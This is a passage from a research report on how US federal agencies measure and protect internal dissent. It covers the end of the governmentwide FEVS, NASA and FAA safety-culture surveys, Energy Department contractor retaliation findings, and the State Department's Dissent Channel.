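In February 2025, OPM announced that it would remove items on gender and 13 questions on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility that it had added in 2022 (Ezell, 2025, *2025 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey and Compliance with Recent Executive Orders*). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, later cancelled the 2025 survey altogether. According to Government Executive (2026), Kupor said the survey needed to drop questions that conflicted with the president's orders and focus on performance and efficiency. This made 2025 the first year without the survey since it became annual.

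In May 2026 Kupor planned to bring back a shorter government-wide survey that year, but by July the plan had changed. Kupor (2026), in *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*, told agencies that OPM would no longer run the survey and that each agency must run its own. Wagner (2026), in *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*, reported the final decision on November 3. Agencies have until the end of the calendar year to carry out their surveys (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends*, 2026).

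The proposed rule cut the questions that every agency must ask from 16 to 10. It kept four unchanged, reworded one, removed 11 and added five, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks to decentralize, revise governmentwide federal employee survey* (2026). The reprisal question was one of the four kept unchanged, and it is number eight on the list in OPM's guide for agencies, the *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026). The final rule also has 10 core questions, so the reprisal question has probably survived.

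Two of the questions OPM removed helped show whether staff think anyone listens. One asked how satisfied employees were with their involvement in decisions that affect their work. The other asked whether they believed their agency would use the survey results to make it a better place to work.

Kupor defends the change by arguing that a central survey was costly and rarely gave managers results they could act on. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that used the survey to rank agencies as workplaces, disagrees and started its own survey after the 2025 cancellation. FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* reports that about 11,000 federal employees answered it in November and December 2025, and that the results are not directly comparable with the FEVS. If those respondents had been spread across agencies in proportion to the 2024 workforce,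 about 180 would have worked at the State Department, 94 at the Energy Department and 18 at the NRC, too few to say much about any of the three.

The second round of the Partnership for Public Service's *Public Service Viewpoint Survey* (2026) ran from October 14 to December 4, 2026. It was open to permanent career employees, who had to take it outside working hours through a link on a public web page. People with strong feelings about their agency are more likely to do that. The survey's listed topics are engagement, workload, leadership and performance, so it probably does not replace the federal employee survey's question about reprisal, which matters most here.

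### What can no longer be compared

There are no FEVS scores for 2025, a year of large changes in the federal workforce. A difference between an agency's 2024 and 2026 scores will reflect both two years of events and a change in survey method, and nobody will be able to separate the two effects.

Comparisons between agencies will also be weaker, even on questions with identical wording. Agencies may now choose whom to invite, when to ask, whether to survey everyone or a sample, and whether to weight the answers. They may also differ in whether they offer a "Do Not Know" option. OPM's guide recommends offering it on questions that agencies add, but its codes for reporting nine of the ten required questions, including the one on reprisal, cover only the five levels of agreement. Suppose 15% of staff at an agency don't know whether they could report a violation safely, and 75% of the rest think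 they could. The old method would give a score of 75%, because it excluded "Do Not Know" answers. If the agency didn't offer that option and those people chose the middle answer, the score would fall to 64%.

Having the employer run the survey is a particular problem for a question about reprisal. Previously, OPM held the answers and the agency's leaders did not. The Partnership for Public Service warns in *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026) that leaders may now find it easier to identify individual responses, and that staff may skip the survey or give favorable answers out of fear. Either would raise the score in the agencies where people are most afraid. An agency could make its survey anonymous, but according to OPM's guide, it could not then send reminders only to those who had not answered, and one person might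 answer twice.

The public will also see less of the results. Agencies must send OPM individual answers to the ten required questions within 90 days and post results on their websites, but each agency decides what to post. An agency can withhold everything if publication would harm national security, and the State and Energy departments might have more reason than most to do so.

The new system could also help agencies study their dissent programs, because it no longer limits how many questions an agency can add. The NRC could ask again about different opinions, or ask directly whether staff trust the DPO program, and the answers would be more useful than the old benchmark. But each added question needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a requirement the Partnership expects to deter agencies, and an agency does not have to send OPM the answers.

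## What do surveys and audits show at NASA, the aviation regulator and the Energy Department?

No published survey or audit seems to measure how staff use or view a formal dissent program at NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Energy Department. The evidence instead covers whether people feel able to raise concerns, and much of it is discouraging. In 2004, NASA staff spoke up readily to colleagues but less readily to managers, and investigators found worse problems in the team behind the 2024 Starliner test flight. At the FAA, 49% of the safety staff who answered a 2019 survey disagreed that the agency follows the data regardless of outside pressure. In independent surveys of Energy Department contractor employees, between 60% and 80% agreed that management does not tolerate retaliation.

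### NASA after the loss of Columbia

The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia concluded that NASA's history and culture had contributed to the accident as much as any technical failure. NASA hired BST, a safety consulting firm, and gave it 30 days to assess that culture and plan how to change it. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) drew on an anonymous online survey, interviews with more than 120 people and earlier reviews.

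NASA invited all its employees and the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California to take the survey. About 45% of NASA employees answered, but only 14% of JPL staff did. BST did not survey contractor employees, although people it interviewed often said that contractors were a key part of NASA's culture.

BST grouped the questions into 11 scales and compared NASA's scores with those of 222 other organizations, including manufacturers and construction firms. A percentile of 62 means NASA scored higher than about 62% of them. The table shows average scores, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for staff with no management or team leadership role.

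| What the questions covered | Average score | NASA's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Whether workers speak up to a co-worker about safety | 4.09 | 98 |
| Whether employees report incidents and deviations | 4.08 | 97 |
| How co-workers treat each other | 3.84 | 92 |
| Whether management is honest, fair and consistent | 3.28 | 77 |
| How well safety concerns travel upward | 3.74 | 62 |
| Whether the organization cares about its employees | 3.07 | 46 |

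NASA staff were unusually willing to challenge a colleague, but their scores for taking a concern to a superior were only a little better than typical. On average, staff rated upward communication higher than management's honesty and fairness, but it ranks at a lower percentile because workers elsewhere also tend to rate it higher. The comparison group is a lenient standard for an agency that launches people into space, and BST thought the shuttle and space station programs should aim for around the 99th percentile on safety.

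Those two programs had some of the best scores for upward communication, which BST thought might reflect the attention the subject had received since the accident. The score for the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which trains astronauts and runs mission control, is unclear because two BST tables conflict. One gives Johnson an average of 3.72 for upward communication and JPL 3.87, while the other puts Johnson in the 73rd percentile and JPL in the 41st. One of the tables seems to have the two rows swapped.

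BST looked for signs that fear had kept employees from responding. It found little difference between the first 10% of responses and the last 10%, but people who answer late may not resemble those who never answer. About 2.6% of respondents did not name their unit, and their scores averaged a quarter of a point lower. At BST's other clients, the median share who did not name their unit was 8.8%.

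The interviews gave a clearer sign of fear. After group sessions, some people waited until the others had left to comment, or handed over written notes. Most of these comments were about barriers to communication. BST also asked staff whether they could raise mission safety concerns without fear of retribution, but it charted the average answer rather than the share who were afraid.

NASA ranked first among federal agencies in a 2003 survey of the best places to work, the same year it lost the space shuttle Columbia. Employees can like their jobs and colleagues at an agency where serious objections don't reach the people who could act on them.

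BST warned that attitudes to safety often improve quickly after an accident and then slip back. It speculated that improvements after the Challenger disaster in 1986 had not lasted because NASA tends to treat a problem as a project with an end date. A later survey with the same questions would show whether this also happened after Columbia, but none seems to be public.

### What NASA has measured since

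None of the NASA-specific questions that BST published is about the formal dissent procedure. NASA's staff surveys included questions about it by 2013, according to the NRC's benchmarking, but no results seem to be public. POGO also found no central file of dissents.

The audit closest to this topic covers NASA's standing review boards, whose independent experts judge whether a project is ready for its next phase. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025) examined 30 programs and projects and surveyed current and former board members and the managers whose work they review. It concluded that members might benefit from being able to give their opinions "without undue influence", and discussed pressure on boards to change scores and recommendations.

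Part of the problem was that, since 2015, the NASA directorates that run the projects have also controlled the boards that review them. The auditors recommended giving board members an independent way to raise issues. This suggests that they thought the existing ways, including the formal dissent procedure, were not enough for this group, though the audit did not assess that procedure.

### Objections during the Starliner flight

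In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. Thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and for a time it could not fully control its movement. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks over whether the two astronauts should come home in it. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX craft in March 2025. Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that NASA at first let the program that oversees Starliner investigate itself. An independent team took over in February 2025, and NASA published the team's report a year later.

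Roberto (2026), a management scholar who had studied the Columbia accident, quotes a long passage of that report in a blog post, *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*. It describes how leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing kept signaling that they were ready for the capsule to leave the station. Many staff thought the leaders were doing this too early and dismissing unresolved concerns about the thrusters. The investigators concluded that staff's belief that program leaders had already decided created "organizational silence". One interviewee recalled people asking, "Why bother?" Another compared disagreeing to "pushing a rock uphill".

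Some interviewees traced this to three leaders' experience with the space shuttle. A shuttle crew with no refuge in orbit and no other way home had no real choice but to accept the risk of the return flight. The Starliner astronauts could stay on the space station, and another spacecraft eventually took them home.

Other staff spoke up. Interviewees described yelling in meetings and people berating safety engineers with their microphones muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quotes the investigators' finding that "numerous interviewees" mentioned "defensive, unhealthy, contentious meetings" early in the mission. A formal dissent procedure is supposed to ensure that someone deals with a concern, but interviewees reported that people labeled questions "too detailed" or "out of scope", with nothing in place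 to ensure that anyone followed up, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*.

The technical authorities, who receive formal dissents, were among those who felt that program leaders undervalued or ignored their input. An engineer who saw program leaders disregard them might reasonably doubt that filing a dissent would help, or might see no need to file because the technical authorities were already making the same argument to people higher up. Either reason could explain an absence of formal dissents, but these findings do not establish whether anyone filed one.

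The objectors eventually got results. Senior officials intervened to make sure the team did more analysis before choosing how to bring the crew home, and NASA chose the cautious option. The investigators thought that senior leaders should have intervened sooner, and that relations improved after changes in Boeing's team. In a memo to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman*, NASA's administrator acknowledged that "the path we took did not reflect NASA at its best" (Isaacman, 2026).

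The investigators were examining what went wrong on one troubled flight, and they quoted unnamed people. Their findings are good evidence that some staff gave up on objecting, but they don't show what percentage of NASA's workforce did. Isaacman told reporters that the failings did not extend to the parts of NASA responsible for the safety of the Artemis II moon mission. An agency-wide survey could have tested that claim, ideally using BST's questions from 2004.

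### The FAA after the 737 MAX crashes

The FAA certifies aircraft and oversees the companies that build and fly them. In April 2019, after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, it promised to improve its safety culture. It commissioned MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, to survey its aviation safety staff in late 2019 and hold focus groups in early 2020. MITRE's draft report is dated February 28, 2020, according to a document list from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA sent Congress the results in August 2020, a month after two of the committee's leaders asked for them.

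Most of the complaints were about industry. Employees said that companies pressed them to meet production deadlines and went over their heads to senior FAA leaders or Congress when employees got in the way, according to FlightGlobal. Staff described an "unwritten code" that favored a more "liberal-minded" approach over a conservative one, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Only 39% thought industry had an appropriate level of influence on safety decisions, according to Bloomberg News' *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020).

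MITRE sent the survey to more than 7,000 people and 25% responded, according to the news report *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*. That is about 1,750 people, of whom 49%, or roughly 860, disagreed that the agency makes "data-driven decisions about safety regardless of external pressure". The true share among all the safety staff could be much lower if the discontented were keener to answer. Suppose that the share who disagreed was 20 points lower among those who did not respond:

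- (25% × 49%) + (75% × 29%) = 34%

The response rate makes the published percentages unreliable, but the problem would not be small even if every non-respondent was satisfied. The 860 who were not satisfied would still be about 12% of the people MITRE asked.

According to a summary by Senator Cantwell's office, MITRE's report found that fear of retribution kept safety employees from reporting safety issues, and that employees felt little happened when they did report something. The Aircraft Certification Service, which approves new aircraft designs, performed worst on these measures. The summary gives no percentage for fear, and Cantwell was using the report to press for changes at the FAA, so it is better evidence that the problem existed than of how common it was.

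Many staff worried that senior officials in the FAA's aviation safety branch were not reinforcing a culture that put safety first. But they saw Steve Dickson, who had become FAA administrator in August 2019, as committed to safety, and MITRE cited a video in which he pushed back against comments from Boeing. An employee might therefore trust the administrator but still fear the managers in between.

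MITRE's published findings cover the general climate in the FAA branch that certifies aircraft. The FAA non-concurrence procedure in the NRC's benchmarking belongs to the air traffic branch, and no survey of its users seems to be public. Dickson responded to the MITRE findings with a confidential, "non-punitive" program for reporting safety issues. That program could reveal hidden hazards, but an engineer who disputes a certification decision that everyone already knows about may need a ruling from someone more senior.

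A 2020 law on aircraft certification required further work on the FAA's safety culture. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the new survey that FAA researchers developed to meet that requirement. Because the survey was new, its scores probably cannot show whether pressure and fear have changed since MITRE's survey.

### Surveys at the Hanford waste plant and other nuclear sites

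The Energy Department has measured whether the contractor employees who do most of its work feel free to raise safety concerns by any route. No published survey seems to have asked them whether they have heard of the department's DPO program or trust it.

The department did much of this work because of a complaint at the Hanford site in Washington State, where a contractor is building a plant to treat radioactive waste. In 2010 a former manager there alleged that he had lost his position for raising serious safety and technical concerns. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department, investigated and reported in 2011 that the plant had a "failed safety culture", and that the department had failed to recognize this and had probably contributed to it. The department agreed to find out whether other sites had the same problem.

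The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the surveys that followed. In *Department of Energy* (2016), GAO approved of the independent reviews that the department's oversight office carried out with outside experts at five other sites. Between 62% and 92% of staff responded to the surveys. On four of the surveys, 60% to 70% of contractor respondents agreed that "management does not tolerate retaliation of any kind for raising concerns". On the fifth, between 65% and 78% agreed, depending on the contractor.

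The department also had organizations at 12 sites assess themselves, and its oversight office found many of these assessments unreliable. People with little survey experience wrote many of the questions, some of which were leading or asked about two things at once. Some employees doubted that their answers were anonymous, because the login screen warned that the computer system might monitor their activity. One organization considered a 25% response rate good. Several reports played down evidence of fear or left it out of the summaries that senior managers were most likely to read.

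Other local surveys had similar problems. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, only 18 of 97 employees answered one contractor's survey. Responses fell off within hours of its launch, after someone asked whether the electronic folder holding the completed forms would protect people's identities. Another survey had a response rate of about 5%.

The Energy Department abandoned its first attempt at the Hanford site's 2012 survey because the survey could have linked people to their answers, according to an employee who helped design it. During the second attempt, participants told the employee that some managers were pressing staff to answer favorably. The consultant running the survey then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect anonymity, and left only a summary that department officials did not find very useful.

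Workers who will not complete an anonymous survey for fear of being traced are unlikely to file a DPO under their own name. This makes the low response rates in these cases informative, even though low rates are often a reason to distrust a survey.

The department had not defined what counted as a good result, so contractors and independent reviewers could judge similar numbers differently.

| Survey at the Hanford waste plant | Statement | Share who agreed | Conclusion |
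|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's own surveys, 2012 to 2014 | I can raise concerns or challenge people at any level without fear | 63% to 74% | Positive |
| Department's independent review, 2014 | Management does not tolerate retaliation for raising concerns | 72% to 80% | "In need of attention" |

The independent reviewers were stricter than the contractor, even though their percentages were higher. The two statements are not equivalent, since a worker may believe that managers forbid retaliation and still fear it. But the contractor had an interest in a good result, and the department's instructions did not stop it from calling a score of 63% good.

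A wording mistake in a later survey made it hard to tell whether the plant was improving. The department says its 2014 survey asked whether management tolerated retaliation, with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). In 2015 it inadvertently asked people to rate the opposite statement, that management did not tolerate retaliation, so 1 changed from the best possible answer to the worst. Anyone who chose 1 again out of habit would have made the plant look worse. The department reversed the 2014 scores to compare the two years, but warned that it had to be "very cautious" about any apparent change.

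### What happens to contractor employees who complain

Most of the evidence about people who raised concerns involves two routes other than formal dissent programs, both open to the same workforce. Employee concerns programs, run by the department and some contractors, take concerns from staff who do not want to go through their managers. The department's whistleblower process for contractor employees, the 708 program, decides retaliation complaints. GAO found problems with both routes.

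Some contractors had placed their concerns programs in the human resources or legal office, where staff may also have to defend the company against the employee who complained. One program manager said that after she confirmed an employee's report of safety violations, the company's top lawyer pressed her to change her conclusion. Concerns taken to the department's own program could still end up with a contractor. From fiscal year 2009 to 2014, the department's program at one site transferred 14% of the concerns it received to contractor organizations and referred another 26% to them. The rules did not require the program to tell the employee first.

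GAO also read 87 complaints that contractor employees filed through the 708 program at ten sites over those six years, or about 15 a year. In a random sample of 30 complete files, 22 employees seemed to have no lawyer, while lawyers had prepared 26 of the contractors' responses. The department usually reimburses contractors' legal costs, at least provisionally. In one case, the department's appeals office dismissed a complaint about unapproved changes to nuclear weapons drawings, and the inspector general later confirmed the changes.

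Even a worker who won a case could not make the department enforce its order against the contractor. The department had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. Its officials told GAO about a subcontractor who lost a contract after reporting safety concerns, and a contractor employee who lost her job, allegedly for cooperating with GAO.

These cases suggest why a contractor employee might hesitate to put a technical objection in writing. They do not show how often contractors retaliate, because employees whose complaints go well have no reason to use the 708 program, and those who expect to lose may not bother.

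### What the Energy Department has changed

GAO made six recommendations to the Energy Department. Three were still open nearly eight years later, when Senator Grassley, who often takes up whistleblowers' cases, wrote to the energy secretary (Grassley, 2024). GAO now lists four as carried out. Since January 2017, for example, the department's rules have made clear that it can fine contractors for retaliation related to nuclear safety. GAO also recommended a review of a trial whistleblower program, but the department never completed it, and GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented.

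One of the four counts for less than it seems to. GAO asked the department to define a chilled work environment and the steps it would take against contractors that created one. In 2023, GAO judged that the department's 2018 policy revision did not set out those steps. GAO has since closed the recommendation, citing the same revision, which it now describes as defining the steps "broadly" through practices the department already had.

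The open recommendation is for a regular, independent measure of whether contractor employees are willing to raise concerns without fear. The department has spent several years assessing the surveys its sites use, and found significant weaknesses in how the questions in several of them were designed and analyzed. It planned to publish the lessons in 2026. Better surveys could make it possible to compare sites fairly. But none of GAO's six recommendations concerned the DPO program, and unless the department adds questions about it, the surveys would not show whether contractor employees know about the program or would use it.

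## Do diplomats trust the State Department's Dissent Channel?

Nobody seems to publish a regular survey of trust in the Dissent Channel, so there is no figure comparable to the 62% of NRC staff who said in 2015 that they would file a DPO. The evidence is interviews with former diplomats, a few confirmed cases of retaliation, and broader workplace surveys. Former diplomats mostly described the channel as a risky last resort that seldom changes policy, although some filers were not harmed. In 2023 a recently retired ambassador called the channel healthier than at any time in his 38-year career. Since then the department has started rating diplomats on "fidelity", and the head of their union has written that dissent can lead to retribution. Even so, more than 700 staff signed one dissent in March 2025.

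### What former diplomats told POGO

POGO's 2020 review seems to be the broadest public study of how staff see the channel. Its investigators read agency and court records, interviewed former career staff and political appointees, and obtained unpublished information from the NRC, the Office of Special Counsel and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). Across six agencies, they found that many employees thought dissent programs were a waste of time and feared retaliation, whichever party held the presidency. They found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy.

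Interviews are a good way to find out what can go wrong, but POGO had no list of filers to sample from, so its findings can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

The main complaint about the Dissent Channel was that replies often restate the administration's position without addressing the merits of the argument. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of interviews with three former diplomats, an article by another, and a 1975 complaint about a "mealy-mouthed" reply. One of the three had resigned over the Iraq war and another had left after a fight with the department over his book, so they may have judged the channel harshly. But the complaints are similar across 40 years, and a filer whose argument goes unaddressed cannot appeal.

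Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who used the channel to challenge the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, doesn't recall getting a formal reply. Someone told him that his message had come up at a National Security Council meeting. Much later, he heard informally from the policy planning staff that it had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". The channel had informed leaders, but for Cassidy the experience was hard to distinguish from being ignored.

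Filing also carries a stigma because it goes over a supervisor's head. Jonathan Addleton, a former ambassador who used the channel in 2012, told POGO that cynical colleagues may suspect a filer of grandstanding. Cassidy advised a colleague not to file unless "this is the issue of her career", since repeated use makes someone look disloyal or unmanageable. Another diplomat, Amelia Shaw, spent six "excruciating" months getting approval for an ordinary cable about citizenship law and still preferred that to the Dissent Channel.

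### Do the messages influence policy?

Berndt and Holzer, who counted the department's retired messages, answered yes in The Foreign Service Journal. They wrote that officials often work dissenting views into policy discussions, adjust a policy or its timing, or invite filers to meet the Secretary. Some dissents changed nothing at first but influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Berndt and Holzer had access to classified files, but they did not count how many messages had any of these effects, and Holzer had recently held a senior post in the office that runs the channel.

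In 2017, the Congressional Research Service looked at the few public dissent messages and concluded that they rarely affect policy. Dissents on Iraq in 2003 and 2004, Syria in 2016 and the travel ban in 2017 do not seem to have shifted the administrations' positions. It identified one exception, a leaked 1992 message on Bosnia that some people credit with helping to bring about the Dayton peace accords three years later.

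Both accounts could be right. The messages that become public tend to concern a president's most contested decisions, which are the hardest to reverse. Dissents about how the department organizes its work have better prospects. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes argued that confused lines of authority for Afghanistan and Pakistan were weakening American diplomacy in the region. According to an award citation from the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union and professional association, his message led the department to reassess its approach. In 2017 Elzar Camper, a security specialist, proposed better vetting of visa applicants. The department's leaders thanked him without addressing his main concerns, but his own bureau used some of his ideas in meetings with National Security Council officials.

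Outsiders know about Holmes and Camper because AFSA gives awards for constructive dissent, so these cases are probably more successful than most.

### What happened to filers

Examples of apparent punishment date back to the first years of the channel.

| Dissent | What happened to the filer | Official finding | Consequence for the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archer Blood on East Pakistan, 1971 | The Nixon administration pressed the Secretary of State to reassign him to Washington | None known | None known |
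| Thomas Boyatt on Cyprus, 1974 | Secretary of State Henry Kissinger took him off his Cyprus assignment, though he later became an ambassador | None known | None known |
| Arthur Purcell on Australia, 1977 | Poor ratings, and pressure that pushed him into retirement | An employment disputes board found retaliation in 1978 and removed the ratings from his file | No penalty, and the ambassador stayed in office for three more years |
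| Two officers in Dublin on a visa for the president of Sinn Féin, 1994 | Retaliation by the ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith | The inspector general confirmed it | A formal reprimand, but she kept her job |

The two official findings involve three filers, very few compared with the 404 messages in the department's retired files. Three is a minimum, though, because filers appear in the table's last two rows only if they complained and then persuaded investigators about someone else's motive. The inspector general told POGO in 2020 that the two most recent formal allegations, from 2014 and 2015, had not been substantiated.

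Retaliation would be easy to hide in the Foreign Service. Officers who are not promoted within a set time must leave. Promotion depends on good assignments, which officers compete for through a process many find opaque, so a manager can end a career with a few lukewarm comments. The law offers little help. According to POGO, the board that hears federal employees' appeals does not protect an objection to a policy if the policy's impropriety is "debatable among reasonable people", as it is in most foreign policy disputes.

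Some diplomats fared well after filing dissents. Holmes was still a diplomat in 2019, six years after his. Bethany Milton, the main author of the 2017 travel ban dissent, told POGO that she never felt any retaliation for it, though she believed that one other person had faced retaliation and chosen to retire quietly instead of fighting it.

### The official who ran the channel

Brian Hook, a political appointee, oversaw the Dissent Channel during the first year of the Trump administration. In November 2019 the department's inspector general found that he had removed a career employee from her job for political reasons. Hook denied doing anything improper. When POGO published its review in July 2020, he was leading the department's work on Iran and had faced no public discipline.

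POGO does not report that the employee had used the channel, so this is not a case of retaliation against a filer. It bears on trust because Hook had been the director of policy planning. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), an older version of the rules in the department's manual, lets the director control who sees each message and what the reply contains. Filers who believe they have suffered reprisal must report it to the inspector general and send a copy to the director, and the two offices then consult about the complaint. This arrangement depends on staff trusting that the director will not hold their opinions against them.

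Three months before the Hook finding, the inspector general reported on the bureau that handles relations with international organizations. Two political appointees there had called staff "disloyal" or "traitors" and sometimes retaliated against people for doing parts of their jobs that the appointees found inconvenient. One told an employee that complaining was pointless because the administration "has my back". The other denied many of the findings. About 50 of the bureau's 300 U.S.-based staff left in roughly a year. POGO argues that diplomats who saw colleagues treated this way for routine work could easily imagine what would happen to someone who filed a dissent.

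### Confidentiality, leaks and Congress

Under the 1998 rules, dissents are confidential but not anonymous. The sample message in the manual begins with the writer's name and post. Copies go to the Secretary, three other senior officials and the chair of the Open Forum, and the director of policy planning can add more readers. Nobody may reveal the author or contents to anyone else. Anyone who does so or retaliates faces discipline ranging from a reprimand to dismissal and, in rare cases, criminal penalties. Performance evaluations may not refer negatively to a dissent.

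Under the Dissent Channel's rules, the head of an embassy or consulate, or a designated subordinate, must authorize sending each message. They do not have to agree with it and may not hold it up, but a filer who is challenging the ambassador may find it hard to keep the ambassador from knowing.

Confidentiality is also hard to maintain when many people sign. The travel ban dissent of January 2017 reached the press, apparently before anyone had formally submitted it. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said that the diplomats "should either get with the program or they can go". Several senators wrote to the Secretary of State that his remark seemed to be a veiled threat.

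Leaks can help a particular dissent, as the Bosnia message may show, and some diplomats are happy to see their arguments in public, but leaks may hurt people who file later. Chas Freeman, a former ambassador to Saudi Arabia, told POGO that people won't write the truth if they fear it will come out. Leaders who expect messages to leak may also come to treat the channel as a press campaign. Boyatt said he never gave his Cyprus memo to Congress or reporters because he thought it would poison managers' attitude to his dissent and everybody else's.

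In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed Boyatt's memo from Secretary of State Kissinger, who argued that handing it over would be a disservice to diplomats who had written in confidence. The committee accepted a blend of several documents instead. Boyatt said the department had cut up his memo and mixed the pieces with "drivel" to disguise it. Because the memo criticized Kissinger, secrecy protected him at least as much as it protected Boyatt. The public did not see the memo for more than 30 years, until the department lost a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that obliged it to release messages over 25 years old.

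The department reportedly found a better compromise in 2016, when it gave Congress the text of a dissent on Syria without the names of its 51 signers. Removing names protects a lone specialist less well, because colleagues might recognize the argument. The Congressional Research Service asked whether giving Congress wider access would discourage dissent, but nobody seems to have measured this. POGO suggests looking at the NRC, which lets filers choose whether to publish their dissent and whether to attach their name.

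### How use follows events and leaders

Use of the channel peaked in 1977 under President Carter and fell sharply under President Reagan. In 1984, many officers told Bird that they feared using it. Alfred Atherton, the head of the Foreign Service's personnel system, replied that the decline might be a success. Leadership explains only part of the decline. Purcell's messages probably swelled the 1977 peak, and he suffered retaliation under Carter, which could have put other people off using the channel before Reagan took office.

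The 2017 travel ban dissent fits less well with the idea that staff speak up when leaders welcome it. About 1,000 people signed it in the second week of an administration that many of them had reason to think hostile. The policy's effect on many staff at once, and the chance to share the risk by signing a joint document, seem to have mattered more than leaders' attitudes.

In late 2023 diplomats reportedly sent dissents urging the Biden administration to support de-escalation of Israel's offensive in Gaza. Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* describes a December AFSA panel where Eric Rubin, the association's recent president, made his remark about the channel's health. He said there had been "some hostility" under Trump and that leaks to the media had made relations worse. Holzer praised the open discussions of Gaza inside the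 department. A department spokesman said Secretary of State Antony Blinken welcomed dissent and hoped people would use the channel.

Rubin's opinion carries some weight because he had just retired, which gave him less reason to flatter anyone, and had helped write a well-known dissent on Bosnia in the 1990s. But he was comparing the channel with its past, which included the Dublin case and Spicer's remark. Holzer still worked for the department. Neither offered figures, and the people most afraid of speaking up were unlikely to speak at a public panel.

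Around the same time, more than 400 of the administration's political appointees and career employees called for a ceasefire in an anonymous open letter. Some of them may not have trusted internal channels to protect them or to have any effect. Others would have worked at agencies with no dissent program, so the letter is weak evidence about the State Department.

### What the department's own survey adds

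The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Status of the Accountability Goal* (2023) reviewed the department's efforts against discrimination, harassment, bullying and toxic management, which were intended partly to give staff better ways to report bad behavior and avoid retaliation. It found that the department was making progress, but that it was too early to judge the results. The department had told Congress that it planned a new office, with an initial staff of 15, to intervene in harassment and bullying cases. The review did not cover the Dissent Channel.

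More than 8,600 State Department employees, about a third of the workforce, answered a department-wide survey in April and May 2022. The most common reason employees gave for not reporting discrimination, harassment or bullying they had experienced was doubt that the person responsible would be held accountable. Of all those asked, 47% disagreed that the department's policies adequately hold offenders accountable, and 51% disagreed that the department properly considers such behavior when filling senior jobs.

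A diplomat deciding whether to file has similar grounds for doubt, since both ambassadors whom officials found to have retaliated kept their posts. The survey took place under the leaders whom Rubin praised the following year. Staff may have expected Blinken to read a dissent with interest and still have worried about the manager who writes their evaluation. The survey also found that senior leaders believed they strongly supported the department's diversity efforts, but the wider workforce disagreed. This is a reason for caution about senior officials' descriptions of the climate for dissent.

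### Since January 2025

In March 2025, more than 700 State Department and USAID staff signed a dissent to Secretary of State Marco Rubio against the second Trump administration's closure of USAID, according to NDTV's *US Diplomats Join Letter To Marco Rubio To Protest Dismantling Of USAID*. The signers argued that the closure would weaken American leadership and leave room for China and Russia. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* reports that they also considered it morally wrong and a violation of workplace protections. Someone had given the outlet a copy, so the dissent again did not stay confidential, and the administration still closed the agency that year.

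Fewer people signed than in 2017, which could reflect more fear, disruption at USAID, or less time to collect names. Some USAID staff may have felt they had little left to lose. AFSA later gave an award to ten people who had used the channel to defend USAID, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) printed their names.

In July 2025 the department laid off more than 200 members of the Foreign Service and over 1,000 civil servants in one day, according to AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025). The union says the cuts ignored merit, but does not say the department singled out people who had dissented. An executive order also ended collective bargaining rights for much of the Foreign Service. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that AFSA has since filed legal complaints over the department's unilateral changes to its manual. These changes matter even where they don't alter the Dissent Channel,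 because filers who suffer reprisal may need a union's help to bring a grievance.

The change most relevant to dissent came that same month, when the department added "fidelity" to the promotion criteria for all members of the Foreign Service. The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Changes Core Precepts* (2025) quotes language about "zealously executing" policy goals. The new criterion could weaken the older rule against mentioning a dissent in an evaluation. A manager could obey that rule, give someone who filed a dissent a low mark for fidelity, and leave no evidence of the reason.

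The department's written policy still protects the channel. Under a page of its manual saved in August 2026, embassy staff may use it "without fear of pressure or penalty", and another State Department page exempts dissent messages from the review required for employees' public statements. But AFSA's president, John Dinkelman, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that "Dissent is not welcome and can lead to retribution", and told a Lawfare podcast that fear of retribution would "close people down".

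AFSA's surveys give some support to this view, though neither report gives results for a question about the Dissent Channel. In the 2025 survey, 98% of respondents reported lower morale. Among those reconsidering their careers, 41% cited fear of being personally targeted. If that group was the third of respondents who had considered leaving early, about 14% of all respondents cited that fear. The fidelity rating was a major or moderate concern for 77% of respondents.

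The survey went only to AFSA's active-duty members, and 2,102 of 6,484 (32%) answered. AFSA was also using the results to lobby Congress, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond. But even if every member who didn't answer was content, nearly a third of the active-duty membership reported lower morale.

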